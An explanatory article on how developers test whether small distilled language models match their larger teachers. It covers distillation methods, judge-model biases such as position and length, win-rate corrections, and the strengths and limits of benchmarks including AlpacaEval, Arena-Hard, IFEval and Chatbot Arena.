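# Do small distilled language models match their larger teachers? How preference and instruction benchmarks measure it

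## What does it mean for a distilled model to match its teacher?

A distilled language model is a small model, called the student, that learns from a larger one, called the teacher. The student is trained to fit the teacher's written answers, ratings of answers or probabilities. Developers often announce that a student matches its teacher, or some other model many times its size. Their evidence is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, and very often the scorer is another language model. A claim that one model matches another can therefore involve four or five models. "Match" can also mean several things, and a student may match its teacher in one sense but not in another.

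A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To write, it draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The usual training sequence, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a collection of text that often contains trillions of tokens. The resulting base model continues text fluently but may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning therefore continues the training on requests paired with good answers. In preference tuning, which follows, a person or another model compares several answers to the same request, and training makes the favoured kind more probable. Developers call a model that has gone through these later stages "aligned". The word has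 a broader meaning elsewhere in AI safety, but in this literature it mostly means that the model does what users ask, in a form they like.

People want small models for practical reasons. At two bytes per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes of memory, while one with seven billion takes up 14, which fits on a good laptop. A smaller model also does less computation for each token it writes, so it is cheaper and usually faster to run. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, adds that an organisation can run a small model on its own hardware for privacy or security, and update it more easily.

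### Four ways to distil

The simplest method is to train the student to copy the teacher's answers. Developers send the teacher a large number of prompts, store its responses, and fine-tune the student on them. This requires only text, so it works even when the teacher is a commercial model whose internals are private. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used this method for the first stage of training Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters. They started with 1.47 million conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model trained on all of them made capitalization errors and prefaced its advice on cleaning a car by saying it had no personal experiences, so they filtered the set down to about 200,000 conversations and trained again.

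A teacher can also score other models' answers. Zephyr's second training stage drew on *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from about 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, four models chosen at random from a pool of 17 wrote answers, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues took the answer with the highest mean score as the preferred one and chose one of the other three at random as the rejected one. They then trained the student with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the student's own probabilities at the start of the stage.

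Preference pairs record which answer the teacher rated higher, but not by how much. In *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) objected that the label is the same whether the preferred answer is slightly more detailed than the other or is harmless where the other is harmful. In their method, the student writes several answers to a prompt. The method scores each answer based on the probability the teacher assigns to its text, then corrects the score using a multiple-choice question in which the teacher picks among the answers. The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for every possible ranking of the answers.

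Where developers can read the teacher's token probabilities, they can train on those directly. Suppose that after the words "The film was" the teacher gives 0.6 to "good", 0.3 to "fine" and 0.1 to "bad". A stored answer contains only one of these words. Matching token probabilities trains the student on all three numbers, and Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, note that this conveys the teacher's relative preferences among the alternatives, which a single label cannot. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

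$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a)\,\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)},$$

where q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and p(a) the student's. A student that gives the three words 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 has a divergence of about 0.12 (with natural logarithms). Training pushes the figure towards zero, which it reaches only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

A student that learns by copying answers or by matching probabilities on stored text trains on text it didn't write, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. An early mistake can lead it into a situation the teacher's examples didn't cover, where it makes more mistakes. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from the older theory of imitation learning: a learner with a small error rate ε on the expert's own examples can fall behind the expert by an amount that grows as ε times the square of the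 task's length, so doubling the length can make the gap up to four times as large.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers during training while the teacher scores them token by token. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) developed the idea for language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, and by 2026 there was enough work on it to fill a survey by Song and Zheng. Thinking Machines compares copying answers to watching a grandmaster play, where a novice sees excellent moves in positions they will never reach. On-policy distillation is closer to having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

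The teacher's scores measure how closely the student agrees with the teacher at each point in the text, and they measure correctness only through that agreement. In an example from Thinking Machines, a small student model treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and misses that the ice melts. The scores penalise the tokens where the reasoning goes wrong but not the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from what the student had already written.

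None of the four methods guarantees that the student ends up close to the teacher. A small model may be unable to represent the teacher's probabilities. A better teacher doesn't always help either. Song and Zheng describe scaling experiments in which, for a student of fixed size and training budget, stronger teachers improved the student up to a point and then made it worse. Developers therefore have to measure how close a given student came.

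### Who wrote, who rated, who judged

Researchers mostly use two kinds of benchmark to test whether a distilled model matches its teacher. A preference benchmark is a set of open-ended prompts, such as requests to explain or draft something, with no single right answer. Either a person or a language model called a judge scores the answers or picks the better of two. AlpacaEval, for instance, has 805 prompts, and its judge chooses between the tested model's answer and that of a fixed opponent. MT-Bench, which usually appears beside it, uses two-turn conversations, and its judge scores each reply from 1 to 10. An instruction benchmark is a set of prompts with checkable requirements, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. A short program often checks these, in which case no judge is needed.

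A reported result on a preference benchmark usually involves models in four roles: writing the text in the training data, rating that text if the method uses ratings, serving as the larger model the student is supposed to match, and scoring the test. A single model can fill several of these roles, and announcements tend to use the word "teacher" without distinguishing between them.

GPT-4 rated the preference data for Zephyr-7B and judged the tests, but the headline comparison was with Meta's Llama-2-Chat-70B. That model was one of the 17 whose answers GPT-4 rated, so some of its text presumably reached Zephyr as preferred or rejected examples. (GPT-4 was also one of the 17, so it rated some of its own answers.) But Llama-2-Chat-70B was one contributor among many and could hardly be called Zephyr's teacher. The claim was therefore that, in GPT-4's judgment, a model trained on GPT-4's ratings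 had matched a model that was not its teacher.

Comparing Zephyr with a model that didn't teach it is reasonable, but testing whether it matches a teacher would have meant comparing it with GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gu and colleagues did compare a student with its teacher, testing a two-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma-2 family against the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model that had taught it. Both kinds of result are cited as evidence that small models match large ones, so a reader has to check which model was the teacher to tell them apart.

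### Four senses of "match"

In the loosest sense, a distilled model matches its teacher when both get the same average score against a common baseline, a fixed model whose answers every tested model is compared with. When Tunstall and colleagues ran AlpacaEval, the baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Zephyr's win rate was the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred Zephyr's answer to text-davinci-003's, and Llama-2-Chat-70B's win rate was calculated the same way. GPT-4 didn't compare the two models' answers directly. Two models can therefore have equal win rates even if the judge would usually prefer one to the other, especially when the baseline is weak. For example, a judge could prefer the student's answer to the baseline's on 90 prompts out of 100, and the teacher's to the baseline's on 90 as well, but still prefer the teacher's answer to the student's on 80. Equal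 average scores on MT-Bench are a match in much the same sense, except that the models share a marking scale instead of a baseline.

A more direct standard is for a judge to compare the student's and teacher's answers side by side and pick the student's half the time, counting a tie as half a win. This rules out the case just described, but a 50% win rate can still come from very different results. The judge may have found the two answers equally good on every prompt, or the teacher may have won every mathematics question and the student every request for chatty advice, with equal numbers of each.

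Another sense of matching is "no worse by more than a margin". Before the test, the developer declares the largest shortfall that still counts as matching, say three percentage points. The student passes if the evidence shows that its true shortfall is smaller than that, or that it is better than its teacher. This is the only one of the four senses that defines how close is close enough, but published claims seem to use it rarely. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Those models were quantized (their parameters were stored at lower precision) rather than distilled, but claims about distilled models take the same form.

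In the strictest sense, a student matches its teacher when it gets exactly the same test items right. Equal scores do not establish this, because on a ten-item test, for example, both models could score eight while missing different items.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 7/10 |
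| Student | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | 7/10 |

Suppose a teacher and its distilled student each score 70% on a ten-item benchmark but disagree on items 6, 7, 8 and 9. Their discordance is the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If b is the number of items only the teacher gets right, c the number only the student gets right, and n the total, then the difference in score is (b − c)/n and the discordance is (b + c)/n. Here b and c are both 2, so the difference in score is zero and the discordance is 40%. If the two items only the teacher gets right are drug-dosage calculations, and the two only the student gets right are requests for limericks, a clinic that replaces the teacher with the student will get worse dosage answers even though the scores are equal.

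Discordance is a coarse measure. Both models get item 10 wrong, but they may make different mistakes, and two correct answers can differ in tone, length and reasoning. A preference benchmark may have no right or wrong answers to count.

The effect is real, but the invented example exaggerates its size, at least for quantized models. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that some answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression, even where overall accuracy had barely changed. Singh later collected 1,707 comparisons between a quantized model and its original from public test records. The two accuracies were exactly equal in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models differed on which items they got right. The median discordance across all 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, on 198 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice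 exam, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and 17.17% went from wrong to right, so the score did not change. Singh warns that such exact cancellation is more likely to happen by chance on a short test, so the median is a better guide.

A quantized model starts as the same network as its original, but a distilled student has fewer parameters than its teacher and may have been pretrained by a different developer. Zephyr, for example, began as Mistral-7B, from the company Mistral. Such a student would probably disagree with its teacher on more items than a quantized copy does with its original, though neither Singh nor Dutta and colleagues measured distilled students. Dutta and colleagues also tested their compressed models on MT-Bench, which requires free-form replies, and found that they did significantly worse than the originals.

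## How does a judge model produce a win rate?

A win rate is an average over several hundred comparisons, one for each prompt in the benchmark. The result of each comparison depends on what the judge reads and how its verdict is counted, and changing either can move a student's score by more than the gap a developer wants to measure.

The judge receives one text containing the user's prompt, the two answers under labels such as "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and an instruction. Some instructions ask only which answer is better. The instruction from the Arena-Hard benchmark, also covered in *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark that tests judges, asks the judge to write its own answer to the prompt and analyse both candidates before deciding. A developer can also supply a correct solution. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023)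 on ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the plain instruction and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

Verdicts come in several forms. Arena-Hard's judge uses five levels, from a clear loss to a clear win, and Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, collapsed these to 0, 0.5 and 1 before averaging. AlpacaEval uses the probability the judge gives to each answer, so a prompt on which the judge leans 70% towards the tested model adds 0.7 to the total rather than 1. Where verdicts are plain wins, losses and ties, the calculation is

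$$\text{win rate} = \frac{W + T/2}{n},$$

where W is the number of wins, T the number of ties and n the number of prompts.

### Position bias and order-swapping

Judges often favour an answer because of the order in which the answers appear. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and when its verdict changed, it usually favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, was consistent in only 24% of cases.

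Newer language-model judges change their verdicts much less often when the two answers swap places. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) counted the verdicts that changed after a swap, beyond those that changed when the same text was sent again. They found 37 and 21 per 100 for two judges of the 2024 generation, and at most 6 for five language models of 2026. These figures aren't comparable with those of Zheng and colleagues, who used near-duplicate answers, because the answers in each pair here differed more in quality. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. All eight showed position bias, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

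The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. In the strict version, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and the result is a tie if the judge's preference changes. If the judge gives probabilities, a developer can average them instead, so an answer that gets 0.8 when shown first and 0.5 when shown second scores 0.65. AlpacaEval asks only once per pair and randomizes the order, so position bias cancels out on average but still adds noise. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that letting the judge choose a tie made position bias stronger.

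Judging each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, works because each answer gets the benefit of first place once. It doubles the number of judgments. The strict version, which records a tie when the two verdicts disagree, also doesn't record which answer the judge leaned towards. This matters a great deal for claims that a student matches its teacher.

| | Teacher preferred in both orders | Student preferred in both orders | Verdict reversed | Student's win rate |
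|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady judge | 60 | 20 | 20 | 30% |
| Position-biased judge | 12 | 4 | 84 | 46% |

Among the verdicts that don't reverse, both judges favour the teacher three to one. The second judge still gives the student a win rate within four points of 50%, because each reversal counts as a tie and adds half a win to each side. A judge that reversed every verdict would produce a 50% win rate for any two models. A win rate near 50% is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good unless the developer also reports how many verdicts were ties.

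In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, kept its verdict on only 22% of the readability pairs when the order of the two texts was swapped. Brocai and Becker argue that this is less damaging than it looks. Reversals cluster on pairs that people also rate as nearly equal. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, was consistent on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and on 96% of the most distant quarter. The few verdicts that Gemma-3-4B kept were enough to rank the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano did, although GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on 78% of pairs.

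That defence holds for ranking items that vary widely in quality. But if a student matches its teacher, the two are a close pair, and Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when the compared models perform similarly.

### Scoring one answer at a time

For MT-Bench's 1-to-10 scores, the judge rates each answer on its own, so there is no order to swap. The number of judgments grows in proportion to the number of models, whereas the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of that number.

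Zheng and colleagues warned that scoring each answer separately may miss subtle differences between two models, and that these scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Good answers also bunch near the top of the scale. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used 29 questions with one answer each from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The researchers had picked pairs of similar quality, so some bunching was to be expected. Still, a better answer can beat one that scores 9.4 by at most 0.6 points.

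A judge's direct scores don't always agree with its pairwise choices. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares the two on the same answers and treats mismatches as a separate kind of unreliability. A student can therefore match its teacher's mean score and still lose most of the pairwise comparisons.

### Removing the effect of length

Early judge models favored long answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier result for 13-billion-parameter models compared with text-davinci-003, the baseline in Zephyr's AlpacaEval test. The models' win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens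 in their answers.

A developer could exploit a judge's preference for longer answers by adding a single sentence to the prompt. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing GPT-4 Turbo with its own ordinary answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. It fits a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to the judge's verdicts:

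$$P(\text{model preferred on prompt } x) = \sigma\big((\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh(\Delta_x) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The first term is the difference in overall strength between the tested model m and the baseline b. In the second term, Δ is the tested answer's length minus the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across the benchmark. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on the tested model. The third term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, where γ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline and the ψ values are how much that difficulty affects each model.

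After the fit, the length difference is set to zero, which removes the middle term, and the remaining probabilities are averaged over all prompts:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma\big((\theta_m - \theta_b) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big).$$

In a benchmark with two prompts, a student slightly weaker than the baseline might have a model term of −0.3. Its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.8, so the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. Only the first prompt suits the student.

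| | Model | Length | Instruction | Probability with length | Probability at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | −0.3 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Prompt 2 | −0.3 | 0.61 | −0.6 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Average | | | | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The student's win rate against the baseline falls from 57%, an apparent win, to 43%, a loss. The second figure is a prediction from the fitted formula, because the judge didn't evaluate any shortened answers.

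On the real leaderboard, the correction was sometimes about this large. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. A model that the company Snorkel built from a Mistral model, with answers more than twice as long as GPT-4's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, which nearly erased its 19-point lead over GPT-4. The gap between GPT-4 Turbo's win rates under concise and detailed prompting also shrank, to 41.9% for concise and 51.6% for detailed.

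Dubois and colleagues also checked the corrected ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The correction can also be gamed. When the researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left the best ones whole, the regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%.

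Length isn't always padding. If a teacher's answers are longer because they cover a case the student's leave out, setting the length difference to zero removes credit the teacher earned. Judges also no longer all have the same length bias. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, all five language models from 2026 were biased against a better answer once it had been padded. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, strongly preferred the longer of two answers to scientific questions, while people showed no clear preference. These results can both be right, because when models write longer answers without being told to, the extra text may contain more than filler. The regression can account for either bias because φ can be negative. Telling the judge to disregard length left at least 97% of the decisions unchanged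 in a check by Hou and colleagues.

### Formatting and tone

Length control corrects for length and whatever varies with it, but a judge that likes bullet points will still favour them when both answers have the same number of words. Dubois and colleagues point out that the regression can include terms for other features, such as the presence of lists. Style control does this by counting each feature in both answers, adding the differences to the regression and predicting the verdict with all the differences set to zero. Chatbot Arena had a style-controlled version of its leaderboard by September 2024, and Xu and colleagues used that version as their human ranking.

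Hou and colleagues estimated the effects of length, number of citations, variety of sources and unshared content together, controlling for the models and the kinds of question. This let them separate features that tend to occur together. Answers with more citations usually draw on more sources too, but people liked a variety of sources and disliked large numbers of citations. Looking at either feature alone could have hidden this.

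Tone is harder to control for because it can't be counted. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and the judges of 2026 were no less susceptible to tone than those of 2024. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, in which case some of the reversals were deserved. To control for tone statistically, a developer would need another model to rate it, and that model would make its own errors. As with length, any such control assumes that the feature doesn't make an answer better, but a heading, for example, can help the reader find the answer.

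### From many verdicts to one scale

When a benchmark compares many models with one another, the result is a grid of win rates, one for each pair. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, reduces the grid to one number per model. It gives each model i a strength θ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

Software then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. The length-control regression uses the same formula with two terms added.

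The formula is easiest to apply with odds. Suppose a student beats the baseline on 60% of prompts, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and its teacher beats the baseline on 75%, or 3 to 1. Dividing 3 by 1.5 gives the teacher 2 to 1 odds of beating the student, a win rate of about 67%. Leaderboards often convert the strengths into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. This teacher would be rated about 120 points above its student.

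If a single scale describes the judge's preferences, two models with equal win rates against the same baseline should each win half of their direct comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit can't test that assumption when every model has been compared only with the baseline, because each model's estimated strength is then just its win rate converted to a different scale.

### A common baseline or a direct comparison

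A developer can compare a student's responses with its teacher's directly, or compare each model's responses with those of a common baseline. Using a baseline is inexpensive and lets the developer add a new model to an existing leaderboard without rerunning the others, but the results can differ from those of a direct comparison.

A baseline that is much weaker or stronger than the two models being compared can hide the difference between them, even if the judge is perfectly consistent. A very weak baseline loses to both models on almost every prompt, and one that is too strong beats both almost every time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried 22 models as baselines on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat all 21 others on about 500 prompts, so those prompts could not separate the other models. Averaged over all pairs of models, the verdicts against o3 differed on 45% of prompts,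 compared with 61% for the mid-ranked o3 Mini, the highest share for any baseline. The ranking based on o3 also agreed least with people's votes. For most of the judges in the study, the choice of baseline affected that agreement more than the choice of judge did.

The other reason is that a judge's preferences may not be transitive, meaning that it can prefer A to B and B to C but also C to A. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. The baseline gives one correct line, the student gives a long list with a mistake in it, and the teacher gives a careful but rambling paragraph. The judge prefers the student's list to the baseline's line because the list looks thorough, and prefers the baseline's line to the teacher's paragraph because the paragraph looks long-winded. But when the judge compares the student with the teacher, the student's mistake is easier to see, and the teacher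 wins. If this happens on 20 prompts out of 100 and all the other comparisons are ties, the student scores 60% against the baseline and the teacher 40%, yet the teacher beats the student by 60% to 40%.

How often a judge gives intransitive verdicts depends on the judge and on how close the answers are. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, Xu and colleagues found them on 4.0% of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 20% throughout. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, the rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Such cycles also occur in human voting, where theorists have studied them since Condorcet in the eighteenth century, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) cites work showing that they are common when the alternatives are nearly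 equal.

Brocai and Becker, however, found essentially no full cycles. Almost all the violations were milder, with A tying B and B tying C, but A beating C. This is reasonable for a judge that can't detect small differences but can detect their sum. Their tests ranked texts by readability and essay quality, which may be closer to a single scale than the mix of accuracy, detail and manner in a chatbot's answers. Xu and colleagues found some intransitive verdicts even on prompts where the order of the answers made no difference to the judge, so position bias can't explain all of them.

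Averaging removes much of this. After combining both orders, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the overall win rates of 20 models, but a distortion of a few points remained. GPT-4 Turbo drew with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 72%. Four points hardly matter when one model is far ahead, but they exceed the three-point margin that a parity claim might set. They can also change the order of closely matched models. When each of the 20 models served in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

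Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This raised the length-controlled rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, a modest gain for many more comparisons. Testing whether a student matches its teacher involves too few models for the extra comparisons to matter. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise using a natural baseline where there is one, and for a distilled student the obvious choice is its teacher. With up to three models, they recommend comparing all the pairs. For a student, its teacher and the same small model before distillation, that means three judgments per prompt, the same number as comparing each with an outside baseline.

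## Which benchmarks should be used, and what does each leave out?

Even a perfectly reliable judge can only compare models on the prompts it receives. Most competent models answer easy requests about equally well, so a teacher's advantage may only appear on hard ones. Some well-known benchmarks also have leaderboards that nobody updates any more, or judge models that OpenAI has switched off.

### Open-ended prompts with a model as judge

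MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2023, has 80 questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10, and a model's result is the mean of all 160 scores. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence begins with the letter A. A student that scored 9 for a lively post and 4 for a rewrite in which several sentences began with other letters would average 6.5 on that question.

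By 2024, MT-Bench could no longer distinguish most strong models from one another. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) calculated a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values) for the score of each of 20 leading models. Only 22.6% of the possible pairs had intervals that did not overlap. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page also lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, the benchmark's standard judge. MT-Bench is now useful mainly for understanding older claims, such as those about Zephyr.

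AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, all without follow-ups. One asks for famous actors who started their careers on Broadway. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and also judges the student's answers against them. The student's score on this prompt is the probability the judge assigns to preferring the student's list of actors over the baseline's. The judge has no reference list, so it may miss a wrong name. Tatsu Lab, the Stanford group behind AlpacaEval, warns that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy, and that the benchmark shouldn't replace human evaluation in decisions such as whether to release a model.

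AlpacaEval's public leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024, according to the software company Klu's guide *What is AlpacaEval?*, so it contains no models from 2025 or 2026. On 26 March 2026, OpenAI shut down the version of GPT-4 Turbo that judged the leaderboard's entries. AlpacaEval's software has offered GPT-4.1 as a judge since August 2025, but Klu notes that scores from a different judge aren't comparable with the published ones.

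Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard because easy prompts made models hard to tell apart. They sorted 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for specialist knowledge. The researchers dropped topics with a low average count and prompts with fewer than six qualities, then took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. A realistic prompt might describe a database query that has become slow on a table of 40 million rows and ask which index would fix it. The judge compares the tested model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, seeing the pair in both orders, so the 500 prompts need 1,000 judgments and cost about $20 per model.

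By late 2024, quite different models were getting nearly identical scores on the first version of Arena-Hard. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a table of results for 72 models, two open models with about 70 billion parameters scored 0.716 and 0.715, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.714. This version used the same judge as AlpacaEval 2.0, so both benchmarks lost their judge on the same day in March 2026.

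Arena-Hard's second version, from 2025, has 750 prompts, 250 of them for creative writing. Developers still report it, and it still separates models. A score of 50 means a draw with the baseline, OpenAI's o3-mini. Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a collection of published scores, lists the open model Qwen3-32B at 44 and DeepSeek R1 at 57.4. The best overall score it listed by June 2026 was 85.9. As scores rise, the baseline becomes too weak to distinguish the strongest models.

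The second version will also lose its original baseline and recommended judge. OpenAI plans to shut down o3-mini, the baseline, on 23 October 2026 and GPT-4.1, the judge, on 14 January 2027. Losing the baseline does little harm because its answers are already on file. Without the judge, nobody can score a new model in the same way, and a substitute may prefer different answers. When Li and colleagues tried four judges on the first version, the rank correlation with human votes was 0.95 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo, but only 0.77 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 for Llama 3 70B. A developer who changes the judge should rescore both the student and the teacher. A judge with downloadable weights avoids the problem, since anyone can keep a copy.

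Lin and colleagues introduced WildBench in 2024. It has 1,024 tasks from real conversations with chatbots and gives the judge a checklist for each one. If a user asks for a vegetarian dinner plan on a £40 budget, the checklist might include whether every dish is vegetarian and whether the total is within budget. This makes the judge less likely to reward an appealing menu that costs £70, although it may still overlook a fault that isn't on the list. WildBench's original judge was also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the last of those versions is due to be shut down on 23 October 2026.

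### Instructions that a program can check

IFEval, from 2023, has about 540 prompts with 25 types of requirement, including length, format and the use of particular words. A prompt might ask for a packing list for a week in Norway, entirely in lowercase, with no commas and exactly four bullet points. Suppose the model writes "Sure! Here is your list:" and then four correct bullets. The reply fails the strict check, which tests the whole text, because the first line contains capital letters. It passes the loose check, which also tries the reply without its first or last line and without some formatting marks.

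| | Strict check | Loose check |
|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | fail | pass |
| No commas | pass | pass |
| Exactly four bullet points | pass | pass |
| Instructions followed | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Whole prompt followed | no | yes |

IFEval has four scores, and papers differ in which they report. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, while *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports the two strict ones. A student's score from one paper may therefore not be comparable to its teacher's score from another.

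These papers appeared in April and August 2026, so researchers still use IFEval, but it no longer separates strong models well. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) reported in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that by July 2025 many leading models scored above 80%, including some with as few as two billion parameters. Their replacement, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new requirements, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. A program counts both and passes or fails the reply. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Newer models have probably done better, so these scores don't show how much room for improvement IFBench leaves in 2026.

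IFBench also has a multi-turn form, in which the user makes an ordinary request, gets an answer, and then asks for a rewrite that meets a new requirement. Scores on the two forms can differ widely. After training on single-turn prompts, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.9% on the single-turn form and 71.7% on the multi-turn form. A student that matches its teacher on one form could still trail on the other.

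A program can check that an email has fewer than 100 words, but it can't easily check whether the email is tactful. FollowBench, another instruction benchmark, includes requirements about style and situation, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning* uses GPT-4o-mini to check them. This extends the test to requests that people often make, but it brings back the biases of a model judge.

### Votes from the public

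Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, collects votes from people who bring their own prompts. A visitor might ask for a polite email declining a wedding invitation, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the warmer one. The site fits model ratings to all the votes. By 2024 it had collected more than a million, with over 10,000 for a typical model.

Arena is still running in 2026. It keeps receiving new prompts, and its visitors judge the answers, so it doesn't depend on a judge model that a company could withdraw. But a visitor may not notice a wrong drug dose or a subtle bug. Dubois and colleagues call the site's ranking a "silver standard" because voters may pay more attention to an answer's surface than to its facts. Votes also take time and money to collect, so a developer can't rely on them to check each new version of a student.

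The voters and their prompts also change over time. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post from the site's founders, discusses why an older version of GPT-4 was rated surprisingly far above a newer one. Visitors may have preferred the older version, but the founders also suggested that the users or their prompts had changed, or that the ratings were unfair because the older version had not faced the newest models. Comparisons between a student and its teacher could have the same problem if their votes were collected in different months.

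### What does agreement with human votes establish?

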